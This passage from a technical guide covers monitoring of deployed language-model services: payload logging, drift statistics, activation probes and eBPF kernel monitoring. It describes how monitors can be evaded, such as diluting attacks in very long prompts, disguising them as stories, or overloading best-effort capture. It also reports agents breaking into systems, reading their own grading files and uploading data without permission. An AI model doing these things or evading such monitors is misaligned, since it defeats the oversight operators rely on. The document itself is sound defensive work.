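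Failing open is often defensible for a service that answers general questions, if the monitor queues the unchecked requests and examines them later. Failing closed is the better default for a model that can delete files or send payments. When the guard model is unavailable, an operator can also let ordinary text through while holding tool calls, or fall back on simple pattern matching.

Neither Red Hat nor Song and Wang say whether their design allows or blocks traffic when a detector times out. An operator can find out by switching the detector off in a test environment and sending a prompt it should block. In production, Red Hat's metrics count detector errors separately from detections. The error count should have its own alert, because a monitor that lets traffic through when its detector fails will record no detections if the detector returns only errors.

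### Checking copies after the answer has gone out

#### Payload logging since 2020

Out-of-band monitors for deployed models are older than today's chat services. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) described a design that many later systems resemble. The design used KFServing and Seldon Core, two systems for serving models on Kubernetes, with Knative, an add-on that starts programs when events arrive and stops them when they are idle.

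In this design, a request goes to the model and the answer returns to the user as usual. Meanwhile, a payload logger copies both and sends them as events to a broker, a program that receives and distributes events. Rules called triggers determine which events each detector receives. One detector might look for outliers (single inputs unlike the training data), another for drift, and another for adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to mislead the model). The detectors can send events too, for example to a program that sends alerts. Each part scales separately, so a surge of work for the drift detector does not take processor time from the model.

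*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial service that captured a model's inputs and outputs without any change to the model's code and analysed them in batches. A background process on the serving machine uploaded a local file of requests and answers to Amazon's storage service whenever the file reached a certain size or age. Once an hour, a separate job analysed the previous hour's data. The engineers added a random delay of up to 20 minutes to each job so that customers' jobs would not all start at once. The analysis of an answer sent at 14:01 could therefore begin as late as 15:20. By then, the service in the running example would have answered more than 45,000 further requests.

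The Amazon system could also summarise data spread across several machines. To track an average, each machine kept only a count and a sum, and the system combined these from all the machines to calculate the average. Two copies of a model service could report their average answer length this way without sending the answers anywhere. An exact median requires all the values, so the engineers used a close approximation.

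#### What KServe does now

KFServing, now called KServe, began in 2019 as a collaboration between Google, IBM, Bloomberg, NVIDIA and Seldon, according to CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts the project. It became independent of its parent project, Kubeflow, in 2022. KServe still uses the 2020 design. KServe's *Payload Logger with Knative Eventing* explains that an operator adds a `logger` setting with the broker's address to a model service's definition, and KServe then sends every request and answer as a separate event. In the documentation's example, the two events carry the same ID, so a detector can match each answer to its request. They also carry the time, the namespace and the name of the service, and a trigger can use such attributes to select events. KServe can also skip the broker and write the logs directly to cloud storage. In Seldon's *Payload Logging*, the default destination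 is a Knative broker, but the operator can also bypass it and send the data straight to Kafka, a widely used system for storing and distributing streams of events.

KServe's developers built these logging features for predictive models, such as classifiers, and KServe's project page still lists payload logging and drift detection under predictive AI. Generative models now have a separate type of service. In *Announcing KServe v0.17*, Sun (2026) declares this service ready for production and describes how it connects to a gateway that can limit each user by tokens instead of requests. The same release lets KServe send logs in batches and adds two file formats suited to later analysis, CSV and Parquet. The logging examples in the documentation use the older type of service, so anyone who runs a language model on the new one should test that copies of its traffic arrive before relying on them.

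#### The case for keeping monitoring separate

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how organisations build responsible-AI measures into working systems. They conclude that monitoring should run separately from inference wherever response time matters, mainly because heavy statistical analysis in the request-handling code slows each answer and reduces the number of requests the server can handle. In one reviewed system, a cybersecurity system built by Reda and colleagues, separate components detected drift within 18 seconds while the model kept answering in about 50 milliseconds at 2,300 requests a second.

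The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is modest. Nirujan and colleagues cite two studies for the conclusion, including Klaise and colleagues' 2020 paper. They report that many of the 44 studies are prototypes or controlled experiments and that few follow a system over a long period of real use. Choosing the studies also required considerable judgement. Two reviewers' initial agreement on the full texts was 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts through discussion.

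An out-of-band monitor can detect a problem only after the answer has gone out. Even if it needed only 18 seconds, the service in the running example would have received another 180 requests by then. This delay hardly matters for drift, which no monitor could establish from a single request, but it matters a great deal for a single dangerous answer. An operator may want both kinds of monitor, with fast checks for dangerous text inline and the statistics out-of-band.

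### Measuring drift with the population stability index

One of the measures that Nirujan and colleagues list is the population stability index (PSI). Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, it compares earlier data with recent data. The operator divides a quantity such as prompt length into bins and calculates the share of requests in each. If e is a bin's expected share, from the earlier period, and a is its actual share now, then

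PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where Σ means the sum over all the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the shares for prompt length have changed like this:

| Prompt length | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 100 to 299 tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 tokens or more | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

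The PSI is about 0.063. No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. The PSI is zero only when all the shares match. If a bin is empty in one period, the formula is undefined, so operators usually merge that bin with its neighbour.

As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This rule doesn't account for the number of requests. If nothing has really changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1) ÷ (number of recent requests), provided the earlier sample is much larger. With three bins and 50 recent requests, the average is 0.04, and a value of 0.063 or more would occur by chance about one time in five. With the 36,000 requests of a full hour, the average is below 0.0001, so a PSI of 0.063 almost certainly reflects a real change,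 though not necessarily an important one.

An operator has to convert free text into numbers or categories before calculating a PSI for it. Length is the simplest choice. Other options are the language of the prompt, a topic assigned by a classifier, or clusters of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The PSI can show that users have begun to write longer prompts or ask more about medicine, which may be a good reason to check a sample of the traffic.

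The PSI cannot show whether an answer was true or harmful. For example, "Take one tablet" and "Take ten tablets" have the same length, language and topic. The PSI is also poor at detecting rare events. Suppose a classifier places dangerous requests in their own bin with perfect accuracy, and their share rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, or from about 4 an hour to 36 in the running example. The PSI is only 0.002, which counts as no change under the rule of thumb. Counting the requests in that bin would be a far better way to detect the increase.

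Klaise and colleagues point out that measuring one feature at a time can also miss changes in how features combine. For example, the shares of long prompts and of French prompts might both stay the same while the long prompts move from English to French. For complex inputs such as images, they recommend compressing each input to fewer numbers, then testing these all together or one by one with a correction for multiple tests. They warned that detecting outliers in real-world data without labelled examples was "far from solved", because models that estimate how likely an input is can score strange inputs higher than normal ones.

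### Reasoning text and tool calls

A monitor can often read more than the final answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and models with tools also write tool calls. The model outputs both as ordinary tokens, and the inference software separates them from the text the user receives. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0*, a system for serving models, describe one parser for reasoning, another for tool calls, and a mechanism that keeps the raw text of a tool call out of a streamed answer.

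The monitor's position therefore also affects whether it can read the reasoning. If the server removes the reasoning before it replies, a gateway in front of the server never receives that text, so the monitor has to read it inside the server or obtain a copy. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, which gives the monitor time to examine it. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, the monitor can examine the text as it is written for about 20 seconds before the answer begins.

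A tool call is a particularly good point to block because it has no effect until the surrounding software executes it. Tool calls also have a fixed structure, so simple rules can handle many of the checks. One rule might restrict a file-reading function to one directory, and another might hold every payment until a person approves it. Judging whether a permitted call makes sense in context requires a guard model, ideally one that can also read the user's request.

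OpenAI uses both inline and out-of-band checks of this kind. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident describes monitors that examine available reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

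The same report describes an inline check in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In a mode called auto-review, another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and asks the user to confirm them or blocks them. In preliminary experiments on agent runs from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that the company has extended this monitoring to all outside customers' use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost". Whether the monitoring justifies that much compute depends partly on how informative the text is. OpenAI has written on its alignment blog that it tries not to apply strong training pressure directly to a model's reasoning, so that it stays readable and informative. But the overview reports that reasoning text is a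 less dependable signal in Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI needs methods that use other signals as well.

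## How can a monitor read what happens inside the model?

To use a model's activations, an operator has to run code inside the inference server. That code can copy the activations out for another program to analyze, or it can analyze them inside the server and send out only a score. Copying the activations out produces far more data.

### Why a sidecar or proxy cannot read activations

Activations sit in GPU memory, and the GPU's driver keeps each process's memory separate. A sidecar therefore cannot read them unless code in the model server gives it access to a block of that memory. A proxy handles only network messages, which contain no activations.

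A monitor also has little time to read the activations. At 50 tokens a second for each user, one pass through the model's 32 layers takes about 20 milliseconds, or 0.6 milliseconds a layer, and the server soon reuses the same memory for later layers. The server keeps some numbers derived from the activations, known as the key-value cache, until the answer is complete, but most probes read the activations themselves.

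The way inference servers run the GPU is a further obstacle. One pass through the model consists of many small GPU programs, and having the machine's main processor (the CPU) start each one separately would slow the server down. According to *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's start-up time, vLLM avoids this by sending dummy data through the model at start-up and recording the exact sequence of GPU operations in a CUDA graph (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs). It then replays the recording for real requests. Each batch size needs its own recording. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, recording took 0.33 seconds for three batch sizes and 1.8 seconds for 60.

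Researchers usually read activations with Python hooks, but Python code cannot run inside a replayed recording. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that such hooks make the GPU wait for the CPU and force the server back to slower ways of running the model. To avoid that slowdown, the operator must install the monitoring code before vLLM records its graphs, so that the code is part of the recording. Adding a new observation point later normally means restarting the server.

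Some monitors also have to act at a particular moment within a pass. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a serving system built for such uses, gives the example of conditional steering. The code tests the activations at one layer and, if they match a certain pattern, adds a list of numbers at a later layer in the same pass to push the model towards refusing.

### What a linear probe computes

A probe turns activations into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the formula

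score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, one layer's list of activations for one token. The probe has a list of 4,096 weights, w, and a constant, b. The dot means the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose h had only three numbers, (1.2, 0.4, 2.0), with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 − 1 = 2.0, and the score would be 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would flag this token.

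To train a probe, developers collect examples that people or other models have labelled, such as harmful and harmless prompts. They run the examples through the model, save the hidden states, and adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, which is −ln(score) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. A score of 0.88 adds about 0.13 to the total mismatch if the example was harmful and about 2.1 if it was harmless.

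Google DeepMind's researchers describe this process for a real product in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from one layer in the middle of the model. Because each label applies to a whole prompt, their linear probe averages w · h over all the prompt's tokens. The training data include harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Without such examples, a probe could learn to recognise the topic of security instead of harmful requests. A high score means only that the activations resemble those of the examples labelled harmful.

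A linear probe takes very little computation. It needs about 8,000 operations per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, or two million times as many.

### How much data leaves the server

The running example handles 7,000 tokens a second, of which 2,000 are in prompts and 5,000 in answers. At two bytes per number, the volumes are:

| What the server sends out | Bytes per token | Per second | Per day |
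|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of all 32 layers | 262,144 (256 KiB) | 1.8 GB | 159 TB |
| Hidden states of one layer | 8,192 | 57 MB | 5 TB |
| One four-byte score per token | 4 | 28 kB | 2.4 GB |

The data in the first row would exceed the capacity of a 10-gigabit network connection, which carries at most 1.25 GB a second. The data in the last row takes up about as much space as the text of the requests and answers. Computing the score inside the server and exporting only the score is the better design for routine monitoring, because it reduces the volume by a factor of more than 65,000 and the probe adds almost no arithmetic.

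Exporting some raw activations is still useful because developers need them to train new probes, and an investigator may want to re-examine an incident with a probe that did not exist at the time. A sample is usually enough. Activations from one layer for one request in a thousand come to about 5 GB a day.

### Copying activations out with DMI-Lib

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, an open-source library from the University of Maryland, to copy activations out of a running model with as little delay as possible. It works with vLLM and with Hugging Face's library for running models.

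#### From the model to the database

The first component is the hook point. A developer adds it by putting two lines of code in the model's definition at the place they want to observe, which can be in the middle or at the end of a layer. The hook point is a native GPU operation instead of a Python function, so vLLM records it in the CUDA graph with the model's other operations. Each time the graph is replayed, the hook point copies the activations to another part of GPU memory, and the model continues running.

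The copy goes into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. DMI-Lib has two. A large one in GPU memory holds the activations, and a small one, which the CPU can check with little overhead, records where each copy starts, how long it is and whether it is ready. A separate list in the CPU's memory records which request and tokens each copy belongs to. DMI-Lib can prepare this list before the pass because the server has already selected what to process, so the GPU never has to wait for the CPU to label the copies.

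The exporter then works in the background. One thread monitors the small ring and moves finished copies to the CPU's memory in batches. A second thread moves them to ordinary memory to free the limited space reserved for transfers. The exporter matches each copy to its label, splits each batch into individual requests and sends the results to a database.

#### Complete or best-effort capture

The ring buffer fills up if the model produces activations faster than the connection between GPU and CPU can carry them. A larger buffer only postpones this. Operators can reduce the load in advance by switching off hook points they don't need, and they can choose one of two policies for when the buffer runs short of space:

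- *Complete capture*, the default, pauses the model until there is room. Every selected activation reaches the exporter, but users wait longer.
- *Best-effort capture* keeps the model running and stops observing some requests. It can drop the newest requests first, or drop requests that don't match a pattern the operator has chosen.

For a safety monitor, best-effort capture has the same weakness as failing open, because an attacker might overload the service deliberately. An operator who chooses best-effort capture should at least record which requests the library dropped.

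#### What it costs

The researchers tested models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has the same number of layers as the model in the running example, and the test conversations were of similar length.

With seven hook points per layer, DMI-Lib added between 0.4% and 6.8% to the running time of batch jobs, in which the server works through a fixed set of requests. Ordinary Python hooks at the same points added 34% to 60%. When DMI-Lib sent every layer's hidden states to CPU memory during online serving on vLLM, the average overhead was about 6% at moderate load. At up to 16 requests a second, it added less than 10% to the time per token. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B took 7.3 milliseconds per token instead of 7.0, an increase that would add about 0.4 seconds to a ten-second answer.

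An overload test gave very different results. The researchers switched on all 325 hook points and had the model only read prompts, which is when it produces activations fastest. The hook points included attention patterns, which are tables of how strongly each token draws on the others. These tables grow with the square of the prompt's length. The overhead was 575% to 726%, so the work took about seven to eight times as long. Python hooks were slower still, at 807%. In a related test, best-effort capture cut the overhead from 692% to 56% by dropping observations of some requests.

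Hook points can also change the model's output slightly, because they stop the GPU software from merging neighbouring operations. In a test with a small model, most hook points did not change the output at all, including those on the hidden states between layers, which a typical probe reads. Hook points on the queries and keys inside attention caused small differences at 16-bit precision.

These are the developers' own measurements, and each online run lasted 30 seconds, with the database in memory instead of on disk. At 1.8 GB a second, that is about 55 GB of data per run. Using a database on disk added about 5% to the running time in a test that lasted only seven minutes. The tests support the claim that DMI-Lib can copy activations without slowing the model much, but they don't establish that an operator could store the output of a busy service for long.

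### vLLM Hook

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in for vLLM that first appeared in March 2026. Its "passive" mode reads activations, and its "active" mode changes them to steer the answer. A configuration file specifies which layers, token positions or attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) to read. A component called a worker captures the selected data inside vLLM, and another called an analyzer turns them into a result.

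Several of its example uses are monitors. One detects prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document gives the model new instructions. It measures how strongly certain attention heads focus on the operator's original instructions, and a low value suggests that the model is following other text instead. Another monitor, a probe for models with tools, reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token and estimates, before the model writes its next action, whether that action will follow an injection in a tool's result. A text monitor can judge the tool call only after the model has written it.

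Yu and colleagues included vLLM Hook in their online tests and found it unusable for live traffic. They report that, at one request a second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long with vLLM Hook as without it, and later tokens took 5 to 8 times as long. Their ranges for the first token are 152 to 252 milliseconds with vLLM Hook and 12 to 34 without it, but a rise from 34 to 252 would be only about sevenfold. They attribute the slowdown to hooks that make the model wait for each copy and prevent vLLM from replaying its CUDA graphs.

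This result needs some caution because Yu and colleagues developed a competing system and had every tool export the hidden states of every layer, whereas vLLM Hook's maintainers advise users to read as little as possible. They also tested version 0. Version 1 builds the capture into the CUDA graphs by default, which removes one of the two causes they identified. Ko and colleagues write that version 1 has "only a small decoding overhead", but they report no figure, so an operator would have to measure it.

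vLLM has a way to extract hidden states of its own, which developers added for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model guesses the next tokens to save time. According to the project page for IBM's *vLLM Hook*, this feature requires loading a draft model, which leaves less GPU memory for requests. Yu and colleagues found that in vLLM 0.17.0 it covered only the reading of the prompt. The page also states that vLLM Hook's delay does not grow with the length of the prompt when it captures only the last token.

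### SingProbe: scoring every token inside the server

DMI-Lib and vLLM Hook mainly supply activations for other code to use. SingProbe, from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, also includes the probes and runs them inside the server. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes versions for 29 open models. It also describes modified copies of vLLM and SGLang, another inference server, that run the probe as part of generating the answer.

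SingProbe reads an early, a middle and a late layer of the model. It is larger than a linear probe and has a small attention layer that can combine information from several tokens. For each token, it returns eight scores for the type of request (seven kinds of risk and "safe"), one for whether the answer so far is unsafe, and one for whether that answer contains invented or false statements. Because the scores arrive as the model writes, the server can stop an answer partway through.

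#### Cost and accuracy

In tests with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, SingProbe added less than 0.5% to the time between tokens. When it also read the prompt, it added 0.9% to 2.3% to the time before the first token, although some of those measurements varied by several percentage points between rounds. The tests went up to 32 simultaneous requests, about a third of the number in progress in the running example.

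The usual measure of accuracy in this field is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

SingProbe's average F1 was 0.867 on six sets of labelled prompts, compared with 0.871 for the best separate guard model. On eight sets of labelled answers, it scored 0.873 and the best guard model scored 0.860. In five collections of mostly harmless material, it falsely flagged 0.08% of prompts and 0.01% of answers. At those rates, a service handling 864,000 requests a day would see about 690 prompts and 90 answers falsely flagged daily. Traffic with more sensitive topics would probably produce more false alarms, because the collections consist largely of school mathematics, programming exercises and general questions.

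The results were weaker when the models wrote their own answers instead of reading prepared ones. These answers had no human labels, so the researchers compared each detector with the majority verdict of three others. SingProbe had the best average F1 of the four detectors on the larger of the two models tested (0.65) and the worst on the smaller one (0.47). Harmful answers were rare, which lowers F1 for every detector, but an operator should still not expect the figure of 0.87 to hold in live use.

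Activations may also give early warning. The team took 500 unfinished answers that were still safe, recorded the probe's score for each, and had the model complete each one eight times. About 2% of the completions became unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. Another program judged the completions, so these labels are imperfect too. The team also did not test whether a guard model could have made the same prediction from the text.

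#### A wrong dose

SingProbe-Med, a version of the probe, looks for medical errors such as the tenfold dose in the earlier example or a medicine unsuitable for the patient. The team tested it on a medical language model with 100 billion parameters.

The probe found only some of the errors. At a setting meant to flag no more than 10% of acceptable answers, it flagged 52% of the harmful ones, and at a limit of 1% it flagged 12%. Where the moment of the error was clear, 55% of the first alarms came at or before that moment. In the running example, the 10% setting could flag as many as 86,000 acceptable answers a day, far too many for people to read. The team instead uses the signal to start an automatic correction, which turned about 13% of the model's erroneous answers into safe ones and made about 2% of its safe answers worse. A probe can therefore pick up some evidence of factual errors,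 but it is not yet a dependable test for them.

### Probes compared with separate guard models

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), Meyoyan and Del Corro measured how much an operator saves by using a probe instead of a guard model. They tested three probes that read every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The simplest takes the average or maximum of the activations, the second learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the third uses attention and has 35 million parameters. The guard models ran before the monitored model and were in memory alongside it.

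The table gives F1 scores as percentages on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts labeled for toxic content. "Same source" means developers trained the monitor on other ToxicChat prompts, and "other source" means they trained it on different data.

| Monitor | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory | F1, same source | F1, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 ms | 6.5 GB | – | – |
| Simple probe | 30 ms | 6.5 GB | 73.5 | 53.3 |
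| Weighted probe | 31 ms | 6.7 GB | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Attention probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB | 84.5 | 72.9 |
| ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88 ms | 8.0 GB | 82.2 | – |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 100 ms | 21.1 GB | – | 70.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123 ms | 22.8 GB | – | – |

The attention probe was at least as accurate as the guard models in these comparisons and used much less memory. On a larger test set, WildGuardMix, it scored 88.6, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that the guard models' scores come from other publications and that the training data differed, so small differences in score mean little.

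The researchers processed one prompt at a time and had the model write only one token. The attention probe's extra 14 milliseconds increased the time in that test by half, but in an answer that takes ten seconds, neither that delay nor the guard models' extra 60 to 100 milliseconds would be very noticeable. For long answers, the advantage that remains is that a probe saves memory and computation.

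All three probes did worse on data from a different source. The simple probe lost 20 points and the attention probe lost 12. Results on familiar data are therefore weak evidence of how a probe will perform on new traffic, particularly if the probe is simple.

### What Google learned from Gemini

Google has used its findings to deploy probes against cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe can work on short prompts but fail on long ones. They do not report how the deployed probes perform on live traffic.

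#### Long prompts

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which an attack request was surrounded by large amounts of ordinary code. The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks.

For example, suppose w · h + b is 5 for each token of a harmful request and −1 for each harmless token. A harmful prompt of 100 tokens has an average of 5 and a score of 0.99. If an attacker places the same 100 tokens among 899,900 harmless ones, the average falls to almost −1 and the score to 0.27.

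One remedy is to use the highest value instead of the average. But in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, many harmless tokens could score high by accident, and one probe of this type flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. For further tests, Google's researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

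#### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The selected probe was somewhat less accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a guard model. Its weighted error, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack, was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 6.2% for the linear probe. The selected probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

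The researchers then combined the two monitors in a cascade, which allows prompts with a low probe score, treats those with a high score as attacks, and sends only the rest to the language model. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to the language model, the error was lower than for either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. In the running example of ten requests a second, the guard model would read less than one request a second and so need far less capacity.

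The probe had more trouble with attackers who reworded their requests. When another model disguised each attack as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks and Flash missed 21%. With known jailbreaks (standard tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), the probe missed only 2.4%, while Flash missed 8.7%. An attacker can try many wordings, and Google's researchers say their methods do little to stop attacks that adapt to the monitor.

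Anthropic has developed similar monitors, called Constitutional Classifiers++. Ant Group's team did not have Anthropic's probes, so it rebuilt the training method and applied it to its own model and data. The choice of training method made little difference, at least on this test. The rebuilt probe had an average F1 of 0.865 on labelled answers, compared with 0.873 for SingProbe and 0.854 for a probe trained with the most basic method.

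### What a probe depends on

A probe works with one version of one model. Its weights refer to positions in the hidden state of a particular layer, and the same position in another model can represent something different. Further training of the same model can also shift the activations enough to make the scores unreliable, although the probe will still return a number between 0 and 1. Developers therefore have to retest a probe after each model update and often retrain it. A guard model that reads text can stay in place when the model it monitors changes.

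The operator also needs access to the model's weights and control of the server that runs the model. A company that buys answers from a provider has neither, so it can only monitor the text and rely on whatever probes the provider runs. Because the probe's code runs in the server's process, a fault in one can affect the other.

Exported activations also need protection because, as Meyoyan and Del Corro point out, they may contain sensitive information from users' prompts. An operator who deletes the text after 30 days but keeps the activations may still be storing that information. Scores contain much less information, which is another reason to export only scores.

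The most serious limitation is that a probe can fail without any sign of trouble. If a new type of attack produces activations unlike those of the harmful examples in the probe's training data, the probe gives it a low score, just as it would a harmless request. Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that a separate guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly, because it can interpret text unlike anything in the probe's training data.

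## What can be seen from the operating system underneath?

An operator can monitor the kernel to see what an AI service does on its machine. Probes and guard models don't show this, because they check only what the model computes or writes. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a node agent there can record the system calls each one makes. A program calls `execve` to run another program, `openat` to open a file and `connect` to reach a network address.

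### How an eBPF program gets into the kernel

Developers used to have two ways to add this kind of recording to Linux. They could persuade the kernel's maintainers to change the source code and then wait years for the new version to spread, or they could write a kernel module, which might corrupt the kernel if it had a bug. eBPF offers a safer way to run small programs there. The *eBPF Documentation* describes how a program is prepared:

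1. A developer writes the program, usually in a restricted form of C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, a general instruction format.
2. The monitor loads the bytecode with a system call named `bpf`. Normally only the administrator (root) or a process with a special privilege can do this.
3. A part of the kernel called the verifier examines every path the program could take. It rejects a program that might never finish, read memory outside its bounds or exceed limits on size and complexity.
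4. A second compiler, inside the kernel, translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions.
5. The monitor attaches the program to a hook, such as a system call, a kernel function or a function in an ordinary application. The program then runs every time execution reaches that hook.

An eBPF program stores its results in maps, data structures that ordinary programs can also read. Many monitors use a ring buffer, like the one in DMI-Lib, to pass events to a process outside the kernel for analysis.

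The verifier checks only that an eBPF program is safe to run, not what it is for. A program that copies every user's prompts can pass, so operators have to control who may load eBPF programs.

A complete monitor can be very short. The following command uses bpftrace, a tool that turns brief scripts into eBPF programs:

```
bpftrace -e 'tracepoint:syscalls:sys_enter_execve {
  printf("%d %d %s -> %s\n", cgroup, pid, comm, str(args.filename));
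}'
```

It prints a line whenever a process on the machine tries to run a program. The line contains the process's control group, process ID and name, and the file it wants to run. Because the hook is at the start of the system call, the output includes attempts that the kernel then rejects.

### From a kernel event to a pod

The number of a control group means little to an operator who wants to know which of 300 services started a shell. The kernel has no record of pods, and the Kubernetes API server has no record of system calls. In a talk on Tetragon, an eBPF monitor made for Kubernetes, Nakamura (2025), in *From Kernel to Kubernetes*, explains how the tool connects the two through the container runtime, the software on each node that starts containers:

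- The eBPF program reads the control group's ID from the process that caused the event.
- When a container starts, the runtime tells Tetragon which control group belongs to which container ID. Tetragon keeps this list in memory.
- Tetragon also keeps a copy of the API server's information about pods, in which it looks up the container ID.

For the running example, a simplified record of a new process could look like this:

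```json
{
  "binary": "/bin/sh",
  "arguments": "-c 'ls /models'",
  "parent": "/usr/bin/python3",
  "container": "model-server",
  "image": "model-server:2.0",
  "pod": "llm-8b",
  "namespace": "default",
  "node": "gpu-node-7",
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:01:22Z"
}
```

The parent process is often the most useful field in the record. When an engineer opens a shell in the container to fix a fault, the record looks similar to that of a shell started by the inference server, but it would normally show a different parent.

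According to Tetragon's *Process lifecycle*, the default settings record only when processes start and end. An operator has to add rules to record file access or network connections. A rule can also kill a process that makes a forbidden system call, so a monitor at the kernel can sometimes stop an action as well as report it.

### The gap between stated purpose and recorded action

The record above shows that the server started a shell to list a directory, but not why. The system calls could be the same whether a user asked an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) to find a file or an attacker took control of the server.

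The agent's own log has the opposite weakness. It contains the request, any reasoning the provider makes available and the tool call, but it may omit much of what happened after the call. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script. If the script reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log contains the command that ran the script, but not the files or hosts involved. A record of system calls contains all of those files and hosts, whether or not the agent reports its actions honestly.

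AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. In the main test, three language models worked on 77 tasks inside OpenAI's Codex tool, three times per task. The researchers then looked at the tasks for which all three runs had passed the usual tests of the final result. The records showed behavior that those tests had missed: in 18% of these cases the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used to grade its work.

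Sysdig, which sells kernel-level monitoring, claims that the kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent writes in its log, as reported in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The figure comes from "early insight" into Sysdig's new product, and the announcement gives no method or sample size. It is plausible, since one command to build a program can start a compiler many times. But most of those processes may be harmless, so the figure indicates how much detail the log omits rather than how much misconduct it misses.

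Investigators need both the kernel monitor's record and the agent's text to understand what happened. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. The agent already had the correct data and uploaded it only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A kernel monitor could have reported the unfamiliar connection, but an investigator would need the agent's text to learn why the agent made it.

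### AgentSight: linking text to system calls

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source monitor that tries to join the two records. It runs on the agent's machine and needs no change to the agent's code.

#### How it works

AgentSight first has to read the agent's conversation with the model, which is normally encrypted. It attaches eBPF programs to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. An application passes readable text to `SSL_write` for encryption and receives decrypted text from `SSL_read`. AgentSight copies the text at these points and reassembles answers that arrive in pieces. A node agent can therefore read encrypted traffic if it can find these functions in each program it monitors.

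Other eBPF programs record new processes and selected system calls, including those that open files or connect to the network. To limit the volume, they pass on only events from the agent and the processes it started, directly or indirectly.

AgentSight then uses three clues to link an answer from the model to the events that followed:

- *Process ancestry*: did the agent, or a process descended from it, cause the event?
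- *Timing*: did the event occur within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the answer?
- *Matching arguments*: does a file name, web address or command in the answer also appear in the system call?

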